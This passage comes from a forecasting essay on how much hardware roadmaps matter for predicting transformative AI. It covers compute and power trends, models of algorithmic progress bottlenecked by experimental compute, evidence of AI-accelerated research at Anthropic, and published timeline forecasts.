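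Data on electrical power support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November 2026 the largest site could draw about 1.04 gigawatts for its computing equipment, and Epoch AI expects the largest one now planned to reach 2.26 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would be a doubling time of about 16 months. Companies may still announce larger sites, and they can spread a training run over several. Nesov had suspected that 2 gigawatts was more likely than 5 in 2028. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* puts the 5-gigawatt systems in 2029 to 2031, at a cost of at least $50 billion a year for training alone.

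The training runs themselves appear to be delayed by less than a year. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the leading models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028. Both estimates are below Nesov's earlier figures, but they imply growth of 3.9-fold a year, slightly faster than his trend. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center* describes slower growth in a broader sample, an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers. The performance of the leading systems in that study grew about 2.6-fold a year, half from more chips and half from better ones.

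Part of the extra money is also paying for higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by 50% in 2027. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $53 would go to things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 on those other things, 9% less than the year before. Multiplying the growth in spending by the usual trend in price-performance would therefore greatly overestimate how much computation the companies get. If memory prices later fell back, buyers would get a one-off gain like the one Nesov's critics expected from NVIDIA's margins.

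The ceiling therefore seems likely to take effect gradually, around 2028 to 2031. That is still a wide range for a hardware forecaster, because at Nesov's rates one more year of rising spending adds as much training compute as two and a half years of progress in price-performance.

### When does the hardware rate change the date?

To see how much the later hardware rate could matter, suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2026 to 2030, the rate measured in Alexander's comparison. Spending then stays flat, and only hardware and algorithms improve. This scenario is generous about spending, because it requires something like the $770 billion system that Nesov doubted anyone would build.

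Growth of 10.7-fold a year is 1.03 orders of magnitude, so effective compute gains 4.12 orders of magnitude by 2030. If the requirement lies R orders of magnitude above the 2026 level, and R is more than 4.12,

arrival year = 2030 + (R − 4.12) ÷ (h + a),

where h and a are the orders of magnitude that hardware and algorithms add each year after 2030.

If transformative AI needs 1,000 times the 2026 supply, supply will reach that level in late 2028, so hardware progress in the 2030s would not affect the date.

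If it needs eight orders of magnitude, 3.88 are still missing in 2030. The table gives the arrival year for three rates of hardware progress. The 1.4-fold rate continues the trend that Nesov used. A slower rate is worth considering because transistor density rises by only about 10% a year in imec's roadmap.

| Algorithmic progress after 2030 | Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year | Hardware improves 1.2-fold a year | Hardware stops improving |
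|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 2036 | 2037 | 2038 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2042 | 2045 | 2052 |
| None | 2057 | 2079 | never |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the two positive hardware rates give arrival dates less than a year apart. The gap is three years if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, and 22 years if they don't improve at all. It grows this quickly because the time to arrival is inversely proportional to h + a, the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms. A small change in h moves the date in proportion to 1 ÷ (h + a)², so if total growth is half as fast, the same error in the hardware forecast moves the date four times as far.

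The long-run rate of hardware progress thus determines the date only when the requirement is high and both spending and algorithms have stalled. Even slight growth in spending reduces its effect. If spending rises 1.1-fold a year after 2030, as in Nesov's revised estimate, and algorithms don't improve, the two dates become 2051 and 2062, and the gap shrinks from 22 years to about 12.

The middle row, where algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, is a partial exception. An end to hardware progress in 2030 would delay arrival by ten years compared with the 1.4-fold trend. A forecaster who expects algorithms to improve at this rate would gain little from knowing whether hardware will improve 1.2-fold or 1.4-fold a year, but quite a lot from knowing whether it will keep improving at all.

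Hardware matters more if rapid spending growth ends earlier. If it ends in 2028 and algorithms stop improving then too, supply meets a requirement of three orders of magnitude in 2034 or 2040, depending on the hardware rate. For a requirement of eight orders of magnitude, the dates are 2069 and 2103.

### How high would the requirement have to be?

Cotra's anchors give a rough check on whether eight orders of magnitude is reasonable. A leading model of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Cotra stated her requirements in FLOP using 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, the 2026 training run is equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP in her units. Three more orders of magnitude would bring the total to 10³³, the median of her genome anchor. Eight would bring it to 10³⁸, ten times the median of her long-horizon anchor.

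Her medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10³⁴, is 4.5 orders of magnitude above the 2026 level. In the example with a ceiling in 2030, supply reaches this anchor in 2031 if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Even if algorithms stop improving, supply reaches it in 2033 or 2035, so the choice between the two hardware rates changes the date by only about two years. Supply reaches the long-horizon anchor in 2035 at either hardware rate if algorithms keep improving at that pace, and in 2050 or 2067 if they stop.

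These conversions depend on the disputed threefold rate and on unconfirmed anchors. They suggest that a hardware forecast for 2050 is of little use to someone who takes Cotra's middle estimates seriously but could be needed by someone who puts substantial weight on her highest ones.

The largest gaps also require algorithms to stop improving at about the same time as spending stops growing. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the two were unrelated, but much less surprising if researchers needed ever more computing power to find better algorithms.

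## Does progress in algorithms depend on hardware?

Algorithms have recently added more to effective compute than hardware has, but researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that before the final training run for a model, a company tests ideas at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. If this work limits how fast algorithms improve, slower growth in computing power will slow that improvement too, and an error in a hardware forecast will affect the predicted date both directly and through its effect on algorithms.

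*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also found that some improvements help more in larger training runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better models 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, they come to 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold a year. One possible reason is that these experiments would not detect improvements that help only at large scale, since leading models in 2026 use about a hundred million times more computation. But the usual estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

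### When experiments set the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what follows if computing power for experiments is the main limit on algorithmic progress. The paper measures AI ability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. (This is unrelated to Cotra's horizon length.) At a 50% success rate, the time horizon for software tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

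They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute and A is the algorithmic gain. In terms of growth rates,

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%.

For algorithms, they use a standard economic model of research:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

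E is the computing power used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If A grows too fast for the available experiments, the denominator outpaces the numerator and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate settles where the two balance:

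growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E.

Algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute used for experiments keeps growing. A company that used the same amount every year would still find improvements, but each year's percentage gain would be smaller than the last.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the total a company uses for both. Combining the equations gives

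growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute.

If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the time horizon. The estimates are 0.454 for γ and, from earlier work on OpenAI, about 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With these values, the time horizon should grow 0.89 times as fast as research compute. In OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate.

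### What the Llama and Qwen models can test

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for models trained with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. The researchers measured some of the time horizons directly and inferred the rest from benchmark scores.

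A single slope for both families explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 94.9% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The line flattened slightly at the top, and the researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The check covers only the link from effective compute to ability, not whether more experiments caused algorithms to improve. Compute grew and algorithms improved steadily from 2019 to 2025, but we would see the same pattern if algorithms had improved for reasons unrelated to compute. In that case, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon by only about a quarter.

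### How long would a slowdown delay AI?

To estimate delays, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which its computing power grows at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. In their model, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the historical trend continued. AI reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than it would on the historical trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

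When the researchers allowed for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

These dates already rely on a hardware forecast, because the researchers assume that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Slower hardware progress would delay the milestones further by making training more expensive and reducing the number of experiments researchers can run on a given budget.

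The effect is large once spending stops growing, because research compute then grows only as fast as price-performance. The earlier example assumed a requirement eight orders of magnitude above the 2026 level and flat spending after 2030. When algorithms improved threefold a year, hardware rates of 1.4-fold and 1.2-fold a year gave arrival dates less than a year apart. If algorithms instead follow the equation above, each order of magnitude of hardware progress raises effective compute by 1.95 orders of magnitude, and the arrival dates are 2044 at the faster hardware rate and 2055 at the slower one.

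That calculation assumes that progress in algorithms slows immediately in 2030. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment takes only months at recent growth rates, but it takes longer when computing power grows slowly. If λ is 1 and algorithms are still improving threefold a year in 2030, the dates become about 2042 and 2050, still eight years apart.

### After a tenfold cut in computing power

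A 2026 calculation with the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI research, gives another estimate of how much compute matters. It compares two companies at the same level of ability. One holds its research compute at the current level, while the other loses 90% of it, with equal cuts to experiments, training and the AI systems that help with research. The second company progresses about six times more slowly in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

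The company keeps the models it has already trained and the algorithms it already knows. But new training now adds effective compute at a tenth of the previous rate, so progress at first slows tenfold. Better algorithms then make each remaining FLOP more useful, and progress partly recovers. If research effort responds to compute with a constant strength, the long-run result is

slowdown = 10^((ε + β) ÷ (1 + β)),

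where ε is the percentage fall in research effort when compute falls by 1%, and β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

The slowdown would be 1, meaning no lasting change in speed, only if research needed no computing power and ideas never became harder to find. It would be 10 if research effort fell in proportion to compute, or if better algorithms were so hard to find that they couldn't make up for any of the loss. For example, ε = 0.5 and β = 1 give a slowdown of 5.6.

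Even if research needed no computing power, β = 1 would give a slowdown of 3.2. The smaller project needs better algorithms than the larger one to reach the same ability with less training compute, so it has already used up more of the easy ideas and has to look for harder ones.

The cut is much more serious than a tenfold shortage would be if algorithms improved independently of hardware. In that case, with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, the shortage would delay every later date by about a year. But when algorithms depend on hardware, remaining progress that would take two years with frozen compute takes about twelve after the cut.

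The sixfold figure depends on weak data, though. The modellers estimated how strongly software progress depends on experiments by polling AI researchers, and they are unsure how fast software is improving now. Their model also treats all training as one continuous run, which leaves out restarts from scratch and probably makes the slowdown look too small.

Errors in hardware forecasts also usually build up gradually. But as a rough guide, the same formula implies that having 4.1 times less compute than expected, the typical error of a ten-year price-performance forecast, would make progress about three times slower.

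### Faster research at Anthropic

Progress can apparently also speed up without faster growth in training compute. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal benchmark scores, training metrics and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

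*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's team would not have been surprised if progress had been 1.3 times or three times as fast as before. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team reached its overall judgement.

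METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms can improve twice as fast only if research compute grows twice as fast. METR's finding is compatible with this, because training runs use only part of a company's research compute. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training took a tenth of OpenAI's total. Anthropic could therefore have greatly increased the compute it used for experiments without training larger models.

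That is the objection in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, which gives their company a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. If compute didn't change, labour would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the speed. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once we count the extra experiments separately.

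Other evidence about researchers' productivity is consistent with both explanations. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. In Tadepalli's model, a true 12-fold gain would speed up progress almost fourfold even without extra compute, which is twice the speedup METR found. Either the staff overestimated the gain, or experiments and other bottlenecks held them back more than they do in the model.

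Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, but AI assistance may not be the cause. Nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, or RL (training by trial and error). Anthropic may have gotten the same one-time boost later. Nobody in 2024 attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents helping with research, because the agents were not yet good enough.

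Still, METR's finding surprised the people who had built the AI Futures Model, a detailed model of this process. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the finding implies AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. The estimate of a sixfold slowdown comes from the same model, so some of its assumptions may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues could not establish which assumptions had failed.

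### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, and two colleagues analysed 13 of these models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

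Loss falls when a company uses more training compute, and also when better algorithms or training data make the same compute more effective. The data therefore show that effective compute grew much faster, but not how much each of these contributed.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation in which hardware is important. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied improvements that human researchers had already found, and then trained larger models with computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

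The older models fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception, scoring about as well as the later GPT-5.5. If the recent fall includes a backlog from those years, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying trend. That average is 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

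Faster-falling loss also doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) stresses that pretraining loss leaves out what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, which was responsible for much of the progress before 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of AI capabilities show no matching break in their trends. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer answers. The loss measurement also has problems, since OpenAI used a small sample of code and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

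The loss data are therefore weaker evidence against the importance of hardware than METR's findings about Anthropic are, because we would expect the same data whether AI had found much better algorithms or OpenAI had finally used computing power it already had.

### Could software progress continue without more hardware?

If AI can do the research, better algorithms produce better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In principle this could continue on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the condition for such progress to keep accelerating:

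effect of existing algorithms on further progress + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1.

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the earlier research equation, the first term is 1 − β, so the contribution from AI has to be larger than β. Fully automating research isn't enough if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

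Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's capabilities index to estimate roughly whether progress could sustain its own acceleration. It would if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, but it seems to be rising. The estimate predates METR's report on Anthropic. In a separate note about the paper, METR (2026) says the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

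How much the bottleneck matters depends on whether labour can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by designing smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, even unlimited labour could only double the amount of research without more compute.

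In the paper's baseline estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the leading training runs, compute may remain a bottleneck even after AI takes over the researchers' work. The data on research compute and wages were poor, so the paper doesn't settle the question. The improvements that help only in large training runs are a reason to expect a bottleneck, because small experiments might not reveal them.

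The next table returns to the example that requires eight orders of magnitude. The last row uses a version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues that includes research labour and gives it about two thirds of the weight. The tenfold yearly growth in AI labour is an arbitrary assumption.

| What drives algorithms after 2030 | Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year | Hardware improves 1.2-fold a year | Hardware stops improving |
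|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated causes, threefold progress a year | 2036 | 2037 | 2038 |
| Experimental compute alone | 2044 | 2055 | never |
| Compute and AI labour, with labour growing tenfold a year | 2035 | 2035 | 2036 |

Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that labour is not the bottleneck therefore matters a lot. They tested a milder alternative, in which human researchers also contribute and their number grows separately from compute. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had been, halving compute growth still reduced time-horizon growth by about 45%. But AI labour can grow much faster than a company can hire. If it keeps growing that fast and can replace experiments, hardware has little influence on when transformative AI arrives.

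### Chip roadmaps assume human engineers

AI that speeds up AI research would probably speed up chip research too. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. Chip companies have supplied that effort by hiring more engineers and spending more money. If AI multiplies the engineers' effort, chip advances will arrive before the dates in a roadmap such as imec's, even if the roadmap was right about what human teams could have done.

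Chip designers write code and test it in simulations before anyone manufactures a chip. METR's evidence of acceleration is strongest for tasks like these, which have clear goals and results that a computer can grade. New materials and manufacturing processes are harder to speed up because people have to build and test physical samples.

Suppose a new manufacturing technology takes 15 years to get from research into production, including five years to build a factory. If AI halved the time for everything except construction, the total would fall to ten years, and a technology that entered research in 2028 would reach production in 2038 instead of 2043. A roadmap that assumes human engineers do the work would therefore stay fairly accurate for several years after AI began to help, then increasingly underestimate progress. Better chip designs for existing factories could arrive much earlier.

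Estimates of physical limits would hold up better than roadmaps. AI engineers might reach the energy limit of conventional chips sooner, but they couldn't raise it without switching to another kind of computing.

The hardware forecasts used to predict AI also depend on progress in AI. A roadmap for 2045 is accurate only if AI has not become good at designing chips well before then. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, today's roadmaps will be poor predictions of the chips of the 2040s.

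### Which years are worth forecasting?

Given these results, hardware forecasts are most useful roughly three to ten years ahead. Companies have already ordered many of their chips for the next two or three years, and the largest uncertainty in that period is how much AI is speeding up research. From about 2029 to 2036, spending will probably grow more slowly, so better hardware will account for more of the growth in compute. Engineers have already begun work on the chips for those years, and factories take too long to build for AI to change the plans completely.

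Errors in that period could also have large effects. After six years, hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year ends up 2.5 times as good as hardware that improves 1.2-fold a year. If progress in algorithms depends on experiments in the way Whitfill and colleagues assume, the difference in effective compute grows to about sixfold.

A hardware forecast should cover the total supply of computing power, including memory and factory capacity, not only the price of a FLOP. Even if chips are cheap, companies can't run more experiments unless manufacturers can make enough of them.

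A detailed hardware roadmap helps beyond about ten years only if AI has not greatly accelerated research by then. AI might not do so if experiments remain a bottleneck, or if current architectures stop improving before they can do the work of researchers.

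## What could a long hardware roadmap tell us if current architectures stop improving?

Forecasters disagree about whether transformative AI will have arrived by the 2040s, partly because they disagree about whether current architectures will keep improving.

### How likely is a wait of more than ten years?

The shortest current forecasts leave little time for such a wait. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

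Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends, such as how much AI speeds up researchers' work and how many research tasks it automates. In most of the results, an AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives between early 2027 and mid-2028. But all these trends come from current architectures, so extending them can't show whether those architectures will stop improving.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expected a much longer wait. He estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and asked when NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level. If revenue kept growing exponentially, it would take seven or eight years. But revenue had grown roughly linearly since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.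 His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. He cited internet companies as a precedent, because their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

Later evidence counts against parts of this case. TrendForce's estimates imply that capital spending by nine large technology companies will rise by nearly $500 billion in 2026, so demand for AI hardware has grown much faster than a straight-line projection from 2023. Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy, but METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Still, a longer boom doesn't refute his argument that such growth eventually slows, since the internet boom lasted ten years.

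Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is itself a reason to spread probability over many years. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He points out that even forecasters known for short timelines have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 when Ord wrote, but put 24% of his probability after January 2037. Kokotajlo also worked on the AI Futures Project's November update, so his figure is probably lower now.

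Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman gave central dates of 2034 and 2035 in a 2025 conversation, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. They said they wouldn't be surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. A proof found with AI came in November 2026, so progress in mathematics has been at the fast end of what they expected.

Apart from Kokotajlo's 24%, the last column infers rough chances from the published medians and probabilities.

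| Forecast | What has to arrive | Central date | Chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 24% |
| Sevilla and Edelman, 2025 | AI that does all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | 2034 or 2035 | somewhat under half |
| Forethought, 2026 | AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world | 2038 | somewhat over half |
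| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | about two thirds |

These forecasts use different milestones, so some of their disagreement is about definitions. Still, in most of them a long wait is likely enough to be worth planning for.

If the wait lasts that long, a stall in current architectures becomes a likely explanation. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that these architectures will stop improving before they become transformative. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that transformative AI will still not have arrived in ten years if they stall, and a 10% chance if they keep improving. The overall chance of a long wait is then 24%, and a stall accounts for two thirds of it. So even a forecaster who thinks a stall is unlikely should take it seriously when thinking about the 2040s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* observes that dates beyond the 2040s now come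 mainly from people who expect the current approach to fail.

Other causes of delay would affect a roadmap differently. Governments might restrict AI development while chips kept improving. Forethought also mentions a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would deprive the West of its biggest source of chips and make most existing roadmaps useless. A stall could also make a roadmap less reliable by cutting the revenue that pays for chip research.

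### When could researchers test other architectures?

The essayist remarked that firm dates for future hardware would let a forecaster assign architectures like "P" and "Q" to different decades. This matters because researchers can't find out whether an architecture works until they have enough computing power to test it.

Neural networks are the usual example of an idea that had to wait for hardware. Researchers had the main method for training them by the 1980s, but neural networks took over the field only after 2012, when one called AlexNet won an image recognition contest. Its developers had trained it on two graphics processors, chips originally developed for video games. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

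Today's chips run fastest on methods that consist mostly of multiplying matrices. An architecture that had to use the ordinary 32-bit circuits of NVIDIA's Rubin instead of its 16-bit tensor cores would get about one-thirtieth as many operations per second from the same chip. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, such an architecture would take about ten years to reach the speed matrix multiplication has now.

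*Biological Anchors* describes a model from the researcher Carl Shulman in which people generally develop new approaches once they have enough computation to experiment with them. The commentator Mark Xu adds that each algorithm has a range in which more computation improves it. Above that range the returns fall steeply, and new algorithms help mainly by extending the range. If this is right, a roadmap could give some indication of when successors to current architectures will appear.

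The history of computer chess only partly supports this. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, compared the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship with later programs. A team could have won that championship while spending about 50 times less on computation if it had modern algorithms, or over 1,000 times less if it had modern hardware. Hardware progress therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But Christiano found that the old algorithms basically couldn't reach the 2015 standard on any amount of hardware.

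The next table shows how a roadmap could be used to estimate when a small research group could afford a given experiment. It assumes that the group can spend $1 million on one experiment and that a dollar buys about 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2026. The second figure is extrapolated from Epoch AI's 2023 estimate, assuming growth of 1.4-fold a year.

| Size of the experiment | Cost in 2026 | Cost falls to $1 million if hardware improves 1.4-fold a year | If it improves 1.2-fold a year |
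|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (a brain's computation during childhood) | $100,000 | already affordable | already affordable |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $10 million | 2033 | 2039 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP (Cotra's lifetime anchor) | $1 billion | 2047 | 2064 |

The rate of hardware improvement strongly affects when universities and small companies could run the biggest of these experiments. It matters less for the leading AI companies, which can already afford them and choose what to test based more on what they think is promising. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, expects these companies to put their full effort into new approaches only when scaling stops producing improvements. If that happens, they will have a lot of hardware with no better use, and could test many architectures within a few years. P and Q might then both be tested in the same decade.

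Yudkowsky's (2021) more basic objection, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is that the arrival date depends on the available computing power, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. A roadmap covers only the computing power, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the prediction.

His best evidence is Hans Moravec's failed forecast of human-level AI for 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to perform ten trillion operations per second by about then, and they did so in 2008, so his hardware forecast was only two years off.

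Progress in neural networks didn't depend only on hardware, either. Yudkowsky recalls that in 2007 the winning entry in a contest to predict film ratings combined 107 models. Its developers couldn't train one larger model instead, because nobody had a standard way to turn much more computation into better results. Wider neural networks helped little, and networks with many layers didn't work. A forecaster with a perfect hardware roadmap in 2000 would have foreseen the graphics processors of 2012, but would also have needed to know that researchers would learn to train deep networks.

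A roadmap can show roughly when an experiment becomes affordable, but the architecture may not work until many years later, if ever. The roadmap can therefore help rule out early dates, at least for methods whose computing needs we can estimate.

### Can hardware give a latest date?

Enough computation might also make a crude method work even if nobody finds a better one. Kokotajlo tries to make this concrete in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) by imagining that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Within five years, developers would be training systems with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³.

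Kokotajlo describes five possible projects. The first is to train a network the size of a human brain on tens of thousands of video games. The second is to build a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, organise copies of it into bureaucracies and let the bureaucracies compete over many generations. The third is to evolve intelligent creatures in a virtual world, though this would have to be a million times more efficient than natural evolution, which Cotra estimates took 10⁴¹ FLOP. The fourth is to search automatically through engineering designs using very detailed simulations. The fifth is to simulate the neurons of a human brain, at about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and test variations on 100,000 brains for 100,000 generations.

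He gave a 90% chance that transformative AI would result, compared with 50% in Cotra's distribution. His arguments supported 99%, but he lowered the figure out of caution and respect for people who disagreed.

If 10³⁵ FLOP is enough to train transformative AI, the year when somebody can first afford that much compute is a rough latest date for its arrival. A leading training run in 2026 takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose training compute grows 3.55-fold a year until 2030, and after that grows only as hardware improves. In the table, algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2020 to 2026 and then stays constant.

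| Does algorithmic progress since 2020 carry over to the crude method? | Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year | Hardware improves 1.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 2049 | 2066 |
| Not at all | 2069 | 2102 |

These improvements seem unlikely to carry over fully, because developers made most of them for language models, and the improvements might not help with simulating evolution or neurons. The rate of hardware progress matters a great deal in either case. The later dates also depend on new kinds of chips, because at the efficiency limit Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, the electricity for 10³⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 trillion.

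But it isn't clear that the crude methods would work. In a comment on the thought experiment, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked why nobody had done the same with a worm if simulating neurons was so promising. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost $3.

Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than humans, because worm genes can specify each neuron individually, while human genes rely on general rules. Shah answered that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost only to $300. He expected the project to fail because nobody knows how to fill in many of the details, such as how to connect the neurons to each other and to their inputs, and searching through the possibilities would soon use up the available computation. Shah's objection to simulating brains is strong,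 but it applies less well to methods based on training neural networks.

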